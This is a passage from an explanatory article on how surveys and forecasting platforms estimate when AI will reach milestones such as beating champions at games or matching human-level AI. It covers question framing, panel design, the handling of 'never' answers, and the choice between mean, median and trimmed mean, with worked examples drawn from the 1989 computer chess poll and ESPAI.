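| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 2093 |

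People at the conference on general intelligence gave the same year as the leading AI researchers for a 50% chance, and a date ten years earlier for a 90% chance. If enthusiasm strongly affected the answers, the gap should have been larger. This is weak evidence against a large bias, since 29 answers are too few to show a difference of a few years. The high response rates at the two conferences also suggest that people are easier to persuade to answer a survey at an event than by email.

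A larger gap appeared between experts and everyone else. In 2017 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, surveyed 200 AI experts, 101 robotics experts and 548 non-experts. Their median years for a 50% chance of human-level AI were 2061, 2065 and 2039, respectively. Both groups of experts were more cautious than the non-experts, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people who build AI tend to be optimistic about it. But the non-experts may have known less about what remained to be done, so the gap doesn't show that the experts weren't optimistic.

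### Asking the same people again

Surveys that draw a new sample each time cannot easily show whether anyone has changed their mind. Between the 2016 and 2022 editions of ESPAI, the median date for StarCraft moved from 2020 to 2025, according to Alexander. That might be because people changed their minds, because the mix of respondents differed, or by chance, since only 24 people answered the question in 2016. Only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016. If both editions gave each person four of the 32 milestones at random, each of those 45 had a 1 in 64 chance of seeing the StarCraft question both times, so we would expect fewer than one of them to have answered it twice.

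A change in who responds can have a large effect on the average forecast, even if nobody changes their view. If half of a sample say 30 years and half say 74, like the Asian and North American forecasts above, the mean is 52 years. If 70% of the next sample say 30 years and the rest say 74, the mean falls to about 43.

Standing panels avoid this by returning to the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its researchers question a group of experts about AI in successive rounds, so they can measure how much each person's answers change. For comparison, they also ask superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

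Surveying the same people in both rounds can measure a change in the mean answer much more precisely than surveying two separate samples. If each round has *n* answers with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the change is σ√(2/*n*) for separate samples and σ√(2(1 − ρ)/*n*) for the same people, where ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers. If people who gave late dates tend to do so again and ρ is 0.8, surveying the same people makes the error less than half as large. Separate samples would need five times as many respondents to match that precision.

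Panels have drawbacks, however. People who agree to answer repeated surveys are probably more interested in forecasting than people who answer a single 12-minute survey, and any resulting bias affects every round. Members also drop out. If a panel keeps 80% of its members from each round to the next, about half of the original group remains after three more rounds. Those who stay may read up on the questions and become less like the experts they were meant to represent, or they may repeat an old answer to avoid looking inconsistent.

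### Volunteers on forecasting platforms

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and make forecasts, including one about Angry Birds. Users gain or lose points based on how well they forecast compared with other users. They don't need to know anything about games or machine learning, though some do, and their main skill may be weighing evidence and avoiding common mistakes. They presumably want a good score, which gives them less reason than a programmer or a professional player to favour one side. The incentive to score well is weaker for a distant milestone, because users get the points only when the question is settled.

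Nobody can calculate a response rate for an open forecasting platform, because there is no list of people invited. Users also choose which questions to answer. Thousands have made forecasts on the most popular questions about general AI, but those who forecast a minor game may be unusually keen on that game.

As Alexander explains, the site's combined prediction gives more weight to users who have been right more often, so the number of forecasters can overstate how many people substantially influence it. Suppose that 10 of 100 users each have ten times the weight of each of the other 90. If everyone's errors are independent and of similar size, the weighted average has as much random error as a plain average of 33 people's predictions. The weighting may still be worthwhile if the ten are better at forecasting games, but a record built mostly on elections and other short-term questions might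 not show whether they are.

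## Asking for a year, a probability or a whole curve

In the 1989 chess poll, 43 people were asked for a single year. For ESPAI, machine-learning researchers gave three numbers per game, and Metaculus users shape a whole probability curve. These formats capture different amounts of detail, and people with similar views also give different forecasts depending on the format.

### A single year

Suppose a respondent believes that each year there is a 10% chance that a program will beat the champion of some game, if none has done so already. The most likely year is the first, because the event can happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened before. The total chance passes 50% in the seventh year, since 1 − 0.9⁷ is 52%. The average wait is ten years. A respondent who wants to be 90% sure of allowing enough time would say 22 years. This person could honestly give any of these four answers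 to the question "In what year will it happen?"

Levy answered 2014 in the 1989 poll, although his own graph had pointed to 1994. The year alone doesn't show whether he had lost faith in the graph or chose a later year to be safe. His 1968 bet was clearer in one respect. He accepted even odds that no program would beat him within ten years, which showed that he put the chance of losing below 50%, though it could have been 45% or 1%.

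### Three points on a curve

In a fixed-probability question, respondents are given a probability and estimate the year by which a milestone is that likely. In a fixed-year question, they are given a date and estimate how likely the milestone is by then. In the 2016 ESPAI, AI Impacts asked some respondents how many years it would be until each game milestone was feasible with "a small chance (10%)", "an even chance (50%)" and "a high chance (90%)". It asked the others for the chance that each milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

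The respondent with the 10% chance every year would answer the fixed-probability question with 1, 7 and 22 years, and the fixed-year question with 65%, 88% and more than 99%. All six answers are points on one cumulative curve, which is why Grace and colleagues, in their paper on the 2016 survey, call the two formats logically equivalent except that they give different points on the curve.

The fixed years can be badly chosen. In the fixed-year format, poker and StarCraft had the same medians: 70% within 10 years, 90% within 20 and 99% within 50. In the fixed-probability format, the median answer for a 50% chance was three years for poker and five for StarCraft. The fixed-year questions missed this difference because they started at ten years. They also gave little information about very distant milestones. For the automation of all human occupations, the fixed-year medians were 0%, 0.01%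 and 3%, while the fixed-probability medians were 50, 90 and 200 years.

Fixed-year answers are also awkward to compare between editions, because "within ten years" meant by 2026 in the first survey and by 2033 in the third. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, points out that researchers can compare such answers only by estimating the curve between the dates they asked about. Respondents typed in numbers and never saw the curves that researchers later fitted to their answers, so they couldn't object to the shape.

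A typing error in 2016 added another mismatch. The question about human-level AI ended at 40 years, while those about occupations and games ended at 50. The 40-year endpoint remained in the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) and in the 2023 edition.

### The same milestones in both formats

ESPAI's organisers assigned the formats at random, so the survey also tests whether the format affects the answers. In 2023 each person kept the same format throughout, which Grace and colleagues say was meant to minimise confusion. The fixed-year group gave later forecasts, although the two groups should have held similar views on average and their answers should have fallen on similar curves. This difference is a framing effect, meaning that it was caused by the form of the question and not by its content.

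Adamczewski illustrates the effect with the job of retail salesperson. In the 2023 data, the median fixed-year answer was a 50% chance of automation by 2043, so about half of that group thought the chance by then was at least 50%. In the fixed-probability group, about 85% expected the chance to reach 50% by 2043 or sooner. The gap was wider for later dates. The median fixed-year answer for 2073 was 90%, but at least 85% of the fixed-probability group expected the chance to reach 90% well before 2073.

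The 2016 medians for games, which AI Impacts published, allow a similar comparison.

| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Go, with a human's amount of practice | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | 10%, 25%, 60% |
| StarCraft II | 2, 5, 10 | 70%, 90%, 99% |
| Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 70%, 90%, 99% |
| Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | 90%, 95%, 99.5% |
| All Atari games, against professional testers | 5, 10, 15 | 50%, 60%, 92.5% |
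| Half of Atari games, against novices | 2, 5, 10 | 40%, 75%, 95% |
| Unfamiliar computer game, at novice level | 5, 10, 15 | 25%, 50%, 80% |

The gap is largest for Go. Half of the fixed-probability group expected a 90% chance within 19.5 years. If the other group had held the same views, its median probability for 20 years would have been at least 90%, but it was 25%. At ten years, the same comparison is 90% against 70% for StarCraft and 90% against 40% for the easier Atari milestone.

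Professional-level Atari is the only milestone for which the two groups' answers match at any point. Both gave a 50% chance within ten years, but the fixed-probability group gave 90% within 15 years, while the fixed-year group gave only 60% within 20. Because only 19 and 20 people answered the two versions, Grace does not find an inconsistency in one milestone very worrying, but she calls the same inconsistency across many milestones "highly suspicious".

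More people answered the questions about human-level AI, and the effect of the format is easier to estimate there. The regression that showed the regional gap in 2016 also included the format, with a coefficient of −0.34 for fixed-probability questions. People who answered those questions therefore gave dates about 29% nearer than otherwise similar people in the fixed-year group (e^−0.34 is 0.71). The standard error was 0.17, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to about 50%. In 2023 the fixed-probability group forecast a 50% chance of human-level AI within 17 years, while the fixed-year group forecast the same chance within 34 years.

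That gap of 17 years is larger than the change between editions, since the combined forecast moved 13 years, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. If the researchers had used only fixed-year questions in 2022 and only fixed-probability questions in 2023, they would have greatly overstated how much opinion had moved. Because they used both formats each time, they could see that even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was fewer years away than the combined 2022 forecast, which was 37 years away. Previous surveys of human-level AI generally used fixed-probability questions, so their dates are likely to be earlier than ESPAI's combined figures even where the experts agree.

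Other features of a question can matter more than the answer format. In 2023, respondents forecast a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be automatable by 2116. Grace and colleagues find this gap surprising because the two events seem nearly the same. They cannot tell how much of it is a framing effect, since the occupations question also came after several questions about particular jobs. ESPAI describes each game milestone only one way, so nobody knows whether a different description would move those dates as much.

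### Why fixed-year questions might give later dates

AI Impacts' short note on the effect, *Chance date bias*, says that workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, also showed it when the researchers were preparing the 2016 survey. The note calls the evidence modest and says that AI Impacts had not seen the bias elsewhere. Grace and colleagues, however, cite earlier forecasting research that found differences between the two formats. Neither source explains the effect, but the published medians allow rough tests of several possible explanations.

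Chance is one possible explanation. If random assignment happened to put more skeptics in the fixed-year group, that group would give later dates on many questions, so agreement across dozens of milestones in a single edition is weaker evidence than it looks. But the effect recurred in 2022 and 2023 and among the Mechanical Turk workers, and the same unlucky draw every time is very unlikely.

The dates in the question might also influence people's answers. Someone who expected a poker win in three years might have given a later forecast after reading "10 years", "20 years" and "50 years". For milestones far more than 50 years away, the same influence should make fixed-year forecasts earlier, but in the survey they were later. The fixed-probability group's median forecast was a 50% chance of automating the job of AI researcher within 50 years, while the fixed-year group's median for the same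 period was 10%.

People may avoid extreme percentages, which would make the fixed-year curves flatter, with higher chances at first and lower chances later. Two milestones outside games fit this explanation well. For assembling LEGO sets and imitating a particular singer, the fixed-year medians at ten years were 57.5% and 60%, against 50% in the other format, but by 20 years the fixed-year medians were lower. Other answers don't fit. The median chance given for full automation within 20 years was 0.01%, and more than a quarter of the 2023 respondents gave a 100% chance for retail work by 2073.

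The fixed-probability answers could instead be too close together. A person who writes "5 years" for a 10% chance may add five years for each of the next two boxes. In seven of the 32 tasks, two of them games, the medians were exactly 5, 10 and 15 years. This would explain why the two Atari forecasts agree at 50% and differ later. It does not explain the gap for Go, where the fixed-probability group put a 10% chance at 3.5 years and the other group put it at ten.

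The explanation that fits most of the results is that people asked "How many years until" assume the milestone will be reached, whereas people asked "How likely" consider that it might never be. This would make fixed-year forecasts later for both near and distant milestones. There are exceptions, such as transcribing speech, where the fixed-year medians were higher at both ten and twenty years, but with about 33 answers split between two formats, one such exception could easily be chance. Adding "if ever" to half of the fixed-probability questions would test the explanation directly.

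Nobody has shown which format is more accurate. Grace and colleagues give the two formats equal weight when they merge the answers into one curve. In their paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, they also conclude that if such small changes in a question move the answers so far, even the combined answer may be unreliable.

### Drawing the whole curve

On Metaculus, users give a full probability distribution over dates. One question concerns Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games, but this did not prove that it could beat the best players. *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman at the board game Diplomacy?* (Metaculus, 2022) shows each user the dates at which the combined curve reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, beside the same three dates for the user's own curve.

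With 98 forecasters, those dates were 4 October 2025, 4 December 2026 and 30 September 2028. The curve is lopsided, with 14 months between the first two dates and almost 22 between the last two. A single answer of "2026" would not have shown this. The forecasters also gave a 5.3% probability to dates after January 2040, where the scale ends.

Another reading appears in the list of related questions beside Metaculus' 2018 question about the chess engine Leela Zero. It is apparently later, because it includes 101 forecasters. Its median is 1 June 2027 and its range is 16 April 2026 to 16 April 2029, so all three dates are about half a year later than before. The dates can shift like this without anyone becoming more pessimistic about machines. If a forecaster always sees a 10% chance of the event happening in the coming year, their median is always about seven years away, so it moves a year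 later for every year that passes without the event.

In a survey that asks for single years, the interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers. The Diplomacy range on Metaculus covers the middle half of the probability on one combined curve, so it would be wide even without any disagreement if every forecaster drew the same wide curve.

### The Delphi method

Researchers can also show respondents what others think and ask them again. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a procedure for this in the 1950s called the Delphi method. The experts answer separately and anonymously. The organisers then send everyone the group's median and quartiles, usually with some of the reasons people gave, and each expert may revise their forecast. The organisers repeat this for several rounds or until the answers stop changing much. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer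 used the method at RAND for long-range forecasts of science and technology.

For the five forecasts from the first section (2030, 2032, 2035, 2040 and 2083), the organisers would report a median of 2035 and a middle half from 2032 to 2040, and ask the people who said 2030 and 2083 to explain their forecasts. The person who said 2083 might have assumed that the program would need a robot arm to move the pieces. After reading the reasons, the group might answer 2031, 2033, 2035, 2038 and 2050. The median would still be 2035, but the middle half would shrink from eight years to five, and the mean would fall from 2044 to about 2037.

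A Delphi organiser running the 1989 chess poll would probably have noticed after the first round if some people meant a single game and others a match. Anonymity also matters in a small field, because a young programmer may find it easier to contradict a former world champion on paper than across a table.

Closer agreement doesn't prove that the forecast has improved, though. The person who moved from 2083 to 2050 may have learned something or may only have disliked being the outlier. Anonymity doesn't rule out the second explanation, because participants still see the majority view even if they don't know who holds it. Once people have seen the median, their errors are no longer independent, so averaging the answers cancels less of the error.

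ESPAI has no such rounds. Respondents answer once without seeing other forecasts, which keeps the answers independent but leaves people unaware of how unusual their views are. In 2016, more than half of those who answered one question thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date of human-level AI, although forecasts varied widely. Metaculus is closer to a continuous Delphi study, since users can see the group's quartiles and change their own forecasts at any time.

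### Room for "never"

An open-ended answer, such as "never" or "after 2100", gives no finite date. Some people in the 1989 poll wrote "never" even though the question asked for a year. ESPAI's online form made that harder. In the 2022 version, the word "years" follows each blank in the fixed-probability format, so a respondent who thinks the chance will never reach 90% has no obvious number to enter.

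Some respondents seem to have entered enormous numbers of years. According to Adamczewski, the mean answer in 2023 for a 90% chance of full automation was about a million years, while the median was 100, so at least one person must have written a million or more. Nobody can seriously forecast labour markets that far ahead, so this was probably a way of saying "never". Other respondents with the same opinion may have skipped the question or written 200. How researchers treat such answers can determine the average.

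Fixed-year questions let people express doubt without inventing a date, but they don't separate "later" from "never". The median respondent gave Go a 60% chance within 50 years and had no way to show how much of the other 40% was for 2070 and how much was for never. Likewise, the 5.3% after January 2040 on the Diplomacy question covers both. On another Metaculus question, about when a woman will first win the world chess championship, the upper quartile is ">2119", beyond the end of the scale.

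A question can also rule out some reasons for answering "never". Before asking about human-level AI, the researchers told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents could then ignore wars and other disasters. The game questions had no such instruction, so only some respondents may have allowed for a disaster in the next 50 years.

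### Round numbers

In the fixed-probability format of the 2016 survey, the median time until AI had an even chance of doing a task was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, and a multiple of five years for 23. The 15 include playing all Atari games, writing a hit song and racing human runners with a two-legged robot. These tasks have little in common, so the shared figure probably reflects a habit of saying "about ten years" more than a precise judgement about each one.

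Rounding can hide a real change and then exaggerate it. For example, if nine people's true estimates are 6, 7, 8 and so on up to 14 years, and everyone with an estimate from 8 to 12 answers "10", the median answer is 10. If progress then makes each person two years more optimistic, the middle estimate falls from 10 to 8, but the median answer is still 10. If every estimate falls by one more year, the middle person answers "7", and the median answer drops by three years at once.

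People round percentages as well, and "50%" is especially ambiguous because it can mean "I have no idea". For nine of the 32 milestones, including all Atari games, the median fixed-year answer for ten years was exactly 50%. Some of the agreement between the two formats on Atari could arise because "10 years" and "50%" are both popular round answers.

Decimals in the results rarely mean that respondents gave more exact answers. With an even number of answers, the median is the midpoint of the middle two, which is probably why the median for Go was 8.5 years. For Angry Birds, the fixed-year median at 50 years was 99.4995%, exactly halfway between 99% and 99.999%.

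## Turning a list of years into one figure: mean, median and outliers

The 43 respondents to the 1989 chess poll gave their forecasts at the sixth World Computer Chess Championship, held in Edmonton, Canada, at the end of May 1989. The event drew 24 teams from nine countries. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, about 300 people watched most of the games. Levy was one of the commentators, and Deep Thought won all five of its games.

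Levy and Monty Newborn published the results two years later in their book *How Computers Play Chess*. A description of the book, which Albillo (1997), in *Chess Bibliography*, reprints, promises "expert insight into just when computers will beat the world's best humans". The experts did not agree on a date. In the 1993 newsgroup thread with Phelps, Jay Whitley passed on five of their answers:

| Respondent | Answer |
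|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, chief designer of Deep Thought | 1994 |
| Larry Kaufman, a strong player who also worked on chess programs | 1995 |
| Robert Hyatt, author of the program Cray Blitz | 2000 |
| David Levy | 2014 |
| David Cahlander | never |

Whitley also gave the mean of the finite answers, which was 2005. The median looked to him like 2000.

If Cahlander was the only person who said "never", those two figures imply that some of the other 38 answers were late dates too. In that case 42 people gave a year, and for the mean to be five years later than 2000, their answers must add up to 210 years more than if everyone had said 2000. Levy's answer adds only 14 of those years, and Hsu's and Kaufman's together subtract 11.

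Two quite different sets of answers could have produced this mean and median. If the earlier half of the answers averaged 1997, then the later half must have averaged 2013, and Levy's 2014 was an ordinary answer for a sceptic. In that case the experts were divided. Alternatively, 40 people could have given years averaging about 2000 while two said 2100, which would mean that nearly all the experts agreed. A reader needs the full list to tell which happened.

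### How one changed answer affects the result

For *n* answers x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the mean is

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / *n*.

If one of *n* respondents changes their answer by *d* years, the sum changes by *d* and the mean by *d*/*n*, regardless of where the answer was in the list.

When *n* answers are sorted from earliest to latest, the median is the answer in position (*n* + 1)/2 if *n* is odd. If *n* is even, it is halfway between the answers in positions *n*/2 and *n*/2 + 1. Changing one answer can affect the median only if that answer was in a middle position or moves into or past one.

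When Whitley asked Hyatt in 1993 whether he still predicted 2000, Hyatt moved his forecast to between 2010 and 2020, saying the solution was farther away than "most of us felt a couple of years ago". He had been struggling with chess programs' inability to judge isolated passed pawns. A passed pawn has no enemy pawns in its way, and an isolated pawn has no friendly pawns beside it to protect it. A pawn that is both sometimes wins the game and sometimes gets captured. A human can usually tell which will happen, but a program could not search far enough ahead to see both sides bring up their pieces. Two weeks earlier, Hyatt's own program had created one of these pawns from a solid position, got tied up defending it, and was lucky to draw.

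If we take Hyatt's new forecast as 2015 and again assume 42 finite answers, the change from 2000 would have raised the mean by 15/42 of a year, or about four months. The effect on the median depends on the neighbouring answers. His original answer was near the middle of the list, so moving it later would shift the middle up by about half a place or one place. If several people had given the round answer 2000, the median would probably have stayed the same.

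Hyatt's phrase "most of us" suggests he thought his colleagues had been too hopeful as well. If all 42 had moved their dates by 15 years, the mean and the median would both have moved by 15, whereas a change in one person's date affects the two differently.

### Eleven invented answers

The following list is invented, but it resembles the Edmonton answers: 1992, 1994, 1995, 1995, 1998, 2000, 2000, 2005, 2010, 2014 and never.

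The ten answers that give a year have a mean of 2000.3. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median of all eleven answers is the sixth, 2000. Without "never", the median is 1999, halfway between 1998 and 2000. The three figures differ by at most 1.3 years, so the choice between them matters little.

Suppose the person who said 2014 had said 2100. The mean rises by 8.6 years to 2008.9, which is later than eight of the ten finite answers. The median stays the same because 2100 takes the same place in the order as 2014.

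A trimmed mean is a compromise between the two. The researcher removes the *k* earliest and the *k* latest answers and takes the mean of the rest:

(xₖ₊₁ + … + xₙ₋ₖ) / (*n* − 2*k*), with the answers in order.

Removing two answers from each end of the invented list takes out 1992, 1994, 2014 and "never". The seven remaining answers have a mean of 2000.4. Replacing 2014 with 2100 doesn't change this mean, since that answer is removed either way. The trimmed mean also avoids the need to turn "never" into a number.

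One can also take the geometric mean of the waiting times. Counted from 1989, the ten waits range from 3 to 25 years. Multiplying them and taking the tenth root gives 9.3 years, or 1998.3. Changing the 2014 answer to 2100 raises the result to 10.8 years, or 1999.8. One late answer affects the geometric mean much less than the ordinary mean because the geometric mean depends on ratios, and a wait of 111 years is only 4.4 times as long as one of 25.

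| Summary | Original list | With 2100 in place of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the finite answers | 2000.3 | 2008.9 |
| Median, with "never" last | 2000 | 2000 |
| Median without "never" | 1999 | 1999 |
| Trimmed mean, two removed from each end | 2000.4 | 2000.4 |
| Geometric mean of the finite waits | 1998.3 | 1999.8 |

Answers at the low end of the scale can distort the geometric mean. A single wait of zero makes the whole product zero, however long the other waits are. One answer of zero to the poker question, like those a few people gave in the 2022 ESPAI, would have put the geometric mean for poker at "now".

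### How many wild answers a summary can withstand

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance with the breakdown point, which is the share of answers that can be made arbitrarily extreme before the summary can become arbitrarily extreme too.

A single bad answer can move the mean by any amount, however large the survey. If one of 43 respondents adds 43 million years to their answer, the mean rises by a million years. An outlier of a given size moves the mean less in a larger survey, but a larger survey is also more likely to include an absurd answer.

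The median of 43 answers is the 22nd when they are sorted by year. As long as 22 people give sensible years, the median stays between the earliest and latest of those years, however wild the other 21 answers are. The share of wild answers that a summary can withstand is called its breakdown point, and for the median it approaches one half in large surveys. No reasonable summary can do better, because once more than half of the answers are wild, you can't tell from the list which ones to believe.

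The trimmed mean can withstand as many extreme answers at one end of the list as it removes from that end, which is two out of eleven (18%) in the invented list. If the people who said 2010 and 2014 had both said 2100, there would be three extreme answers, counting "never". Trimming would remove only two of them, and the trimmed mean would rise from 2000.4 to 2013.3.

The median can still move a lot despite its high breakdown point. Suppose the four most hopeful people in the invented list (1992, 1994, 1995 and 1995) change their minds and say "never". The list is now 1998, 2000, 2000, 2005, 2010, 2014 and five nevers. The sixth answer is 2014, so the median has moved by 14 years. The breakdown point guarantees only that the median is still an ordinary year that somebody gave. A large move is appropriate here, because four of the eleven people have completely changed their opinion.

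### What to do with "never"

Levy and Newborn's figure of 2005 is a mean of the answers that named a year, so it leaves out anyone who said "never". This is the usual solution, since "never" can't be averaged, but it excludes the most sceptical people from a figure meant to describe the whole group.

Leaving out the "never" answers can even make the mean move in the wrong direction. If the person who said 2014 in the invented list changes to "never", the group has become more pessimistic. But that person drops out of the calculation, so the finite mean falls from 2000.3 to 1998.8, as if the experts had become more hopeful. The median without the "never" answers also falls, from 1999 to 1998, while the median with "never" ranked last stays at 2000.

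Replacing "never" with a distant year keeps the sceptics in, but the choice of year is arbitrary and strongly affects the mean. If Cahlander was the only one of the 43 to say "never", counting his answer as 2100 gives an Edmonton mean of 2007. Counting it as 2500 gives 2016, and counting it as 3000 gives 2028.

Ranking "never" last avoids that choice, because the median depends only on "never" being later than any year in the list. Dropping *k* nevers instead moves the middle of the list *k*/2 places earlier. For one "never" in 43 answers, that is half a place, which would seldom matter, but for ten it would be five places. The median fails to give a year only when more than half of the respondents say "never", in which case "never" fairly describes the typical respondent's view.

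Ranking a "never" last is right only if the respondent expects the event later than everyone else does. In the 1993 newsgroup thread, five readers gave a forecast for a match or series: Eassa said 2003, Thorat 2008, Hyatt 2010–2020, Don Wedding 2020 and Rubin "never". If we count Hyatt as 2015, the median is 2015 with Rubin last and 2011.5 without him. But Rubin said "never" because he expected champions to refuse to play, not because he doubted the machines. To forecast when programs would be stronger than the champion, it would be better to leave out his answer to the match question than to count him as the greatest sceptic. Whitley gives no reason for Cahlander's "never", so we can't tell whether to rank it last or leave it out.

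The simplest safeguard is to report the number of "never" answers next to the average. A median of 2000 describes a very different group when 1 of 43 respondents answered "never" than when 15 of 43 did.

### A mean of 784,000 years

In a small poll, someone can read every answer and notice a strange one. ESPAI has far more respondents, and some of them entered enormous numbers of years. Adamczewski published summaries of the raw 2023 answers to the fixed-probability questions, before any curves were fitted to them. In the table, the 15th percentile is the number of years that 15% of respondents answered at or below, and the 85th percentile is the number that 85% answered at or below.

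| Question | Mean (years) | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations automatable, 10% chance | 508,000 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| All occupations automatable, 50% chance | 784,000 | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| All occupations automatable, 90% chance | 1,010,000 | 35 | 100 | 500 |
| Human-level AI, 10% chance | 41 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Human-level AI, 50% chance | 1,310 | 7 | 20 | 50 |
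| Human-level AI, 90% chance | 457,000 | 15 | 50 | 100 |

In every row, the mean is later than the 85th percentile, so at least 85% of respondents gave a date earlier than the mean. For a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the mean is more than 11,000 times the median.

The mean of 784,000 years comes almost entirely from a small share of the answers. At least 85% of the answers were 200 years or less, and together these contribute no more than 170 years to the mean. The remaining answers must therefore average at least 5.2 million years. Most of these were probably a few hundred or a few thousand years, and a very small number were in the hundreds of millions or more, so the mean depends almost entirely on how large those few answers were.

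Adamczewski explains that this is bound to happen with years, because a forecast can't go below zero but has no upper limit. An extreme optimist can therefore pull the mean down only a little. A respondent who expects human-level AI tomorrow instead of in 20 years takes 20 years off the sum, while one who answers a million years adds about a million.

Trimming would fix the problem. If we removed the earliest 15% and latest 15% of the answers for when full automation would have a 50% chance of happening, the remaining answers would all lie between 20 and 200 years, and so would the trimmed mean.

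An extreme answer can distort the mean just as easily for the game questions, since they also ask for a number of years and have far fewer answers. If 18 of the people who answered about poker in 2016 were in the fixed-probability group, and one of them had answered a million years for a 50% chance, the mean would have been more than 55,000 years, compared with a median of about three.

Means behave much better in the fixed-year format. A probability can't be below 0% or above 100%, so one respondent out of *n* can never move the mean by more than 100/*n* percentage points. Among 400 people, somebody who changes from 0% to 100% moves it by a quarter of a point. These are the 2023 results:

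| Question | Within | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations automatable | 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
| | 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
| | 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |
| Human-level AI | 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| | 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| | 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |

The mean and median still differ here, especially for the automation of all occupations, but the mean is now higher because a minority gave high chances while most people gave very low ones. For 50 years ahead, at least 15% of the group gave a chance of 60% or more, and their answers contribute at least 9 percentage points to the mean of 24.7%.

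Using the mean instead of the median therefore makes researchers look absurdly sceptical when they answer in years, but more optimistic when they answer in probabilities. A reader who sees only "the average expert" in a headline needs to know which average was used and whether people were asked for years or probabilities.

### The case for the mean

The mean has advantages when the answers are reasonable, even though it produced the figure of 784,000 years.

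The mean uses all the information in each answer, while the median ignores how far an answer is from the middle. Hsu said 1994 in Edmonton, but the median would still have been about 2000 if he had said 1999. This matters because people who give outlying answers sometimes know something that the rest of the group doesn't. Hsu was designing the strongest chess machine in the world and was unusually well placed to judge what its successor, Deep Blue, might do. When Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of chess predictions after Deep Blue's victory, he looked at who had been nearly right and by what margin, which is possible only if the individual answers are kept.

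The mean can also be more precise. If people's errors follow a normal distribution, the variance of the median in a large sample is π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the mean, so the median of 43 answers is about as reliable as the mean of 27. With long-tailed errors, the median can be more precise. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, the mean needs twice as many answers as the median to reach the same precision. Forecast dates usually have a long tail on the late side, so the median tends to suit them better.

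The mean has another advantage when opinion is split into two camps. Suppose six of eleven people say 1995 and the other five say 2040. The median is 1995. If one of the six switches to 2040, the median jumps 45 years to 2040, while the mean moves by only about four, from about 2015 to about 2020. The median is resistant to extreme answers but can be very unstable if there is a gap in the middle of the list. Neither figure describes such a group well, though, and the original mean of 2015 is a year that nobody in the group gave.

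Finally, the mean is the right figure for some practical purposes. For example, a sponsor might agree in 1989 to pay £1,000 a year towards computer chess until a program beats the champion. If the sponsor treats the ten finite answers in the invented list as equally likely, with 2100 in place of 2014, the mean wait is 19.9 years and the expected cost is £19,900. The median wait of ten years would suggest only £10,000, and would leave out the one case in ten in which the payments total £111,000. The mean minimises the average squared distance from the answers, while the median minimises the average distance, so the mean suits someone for whom a large miss is disproportionately bad, provided they believe the extreme answers.

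### Galton, the jury and the ox

Francis Galton, an English scientist and pioneer of statistics, discussed the same choice in a letter to the journal *Nature* in February 1907. He considered a jury that has to agree on damages when each juror has a different sum in mind. He rejected the mean because it would give power to "cranks" in proportion to their crankiness. He preferred the median because a majority would vote against any other sum as too high or too low.

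Experts with something to gain can also distort the mean. One person can move the mean of 43 forecasts by five years by adding 215 years to their own answer. A professional player who wanted machines to seem hopeless could do this by answering 2215 instead of 2000. Exaggerating this way doesn't move the median if the respondent's honest answer is already later than the median. For example, if the median is earlier than 2014, an answer of 2014 affects it exactly as much as an answer of 2215.

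In March, in an article called *Vox Populi*, Galton tested the idea on a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors had paid sixpence to guess the weight of an ox after it was slaughtered and dressed. The median guess on the 787 legible tickets was 1,207 pounds. The dressed ox weighed 1,198 pounds, so the median was less than 1% too high.

A reader, Reginald Hooker, objected that the mean might be even better, and estimated it at about 1,196 pounds from Galton's table of percentiles. Galton then gave the mean of the tickets themselves, which was 1,197 pounds. That was one pound off the true weight, while the median he preferred was nine pounds off.

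This favours the mean, but the conditions were unusually good for it. Everyone could see the ox, and many, such as butchers and farmers, had handled similar animals. They had paid to enter and could win a prize for accuracy, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The middle half of the guesses lay between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds, a range of only about 6% of the median. Nobody could sensibly answer "never" or a million pounds. This was also only one ox, so the mean could have come closer by luck.

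The Edmonton respondents were forecasting an event that might be decades away or might never happen, and at least one of them thought it never would. The median, with "never" ranked last, is the safer single figure for a list like that. The mean is reasonable for guesses like those in Plymouth, and for survey answers given as probabilities, where even an extreme answer can't go below 0% or above 100%.

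## Combining whole probability curves

Respondents to the 1989 chess poll gave one year each, so a mean or a median could summarise their answers. ESPAI respondents gave three points per milestone. Half the respondents answered in years and the other half in probabilities. To combine these answers, the researchers turn each person's three points into a cumulative curve and then merge the curves into one.

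### From three answers to a pooled curve

In the 2023 edition, Grace and colleagues first cleaned the data. Some people had typed a calendar year where the form asked for a number of years, so the researchers converted these answers, changing 2033 to 10, for example. They removed sets of answers in which the probability fell over time, a mistake that 196 people made at least once. They also replaced "never" with 100,000,000 years.

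Next, they fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. Statisticians often use gamma curves for waiting times. The curve starts at zero today and rises towards 100%:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, integrated from 0 to t/θ.

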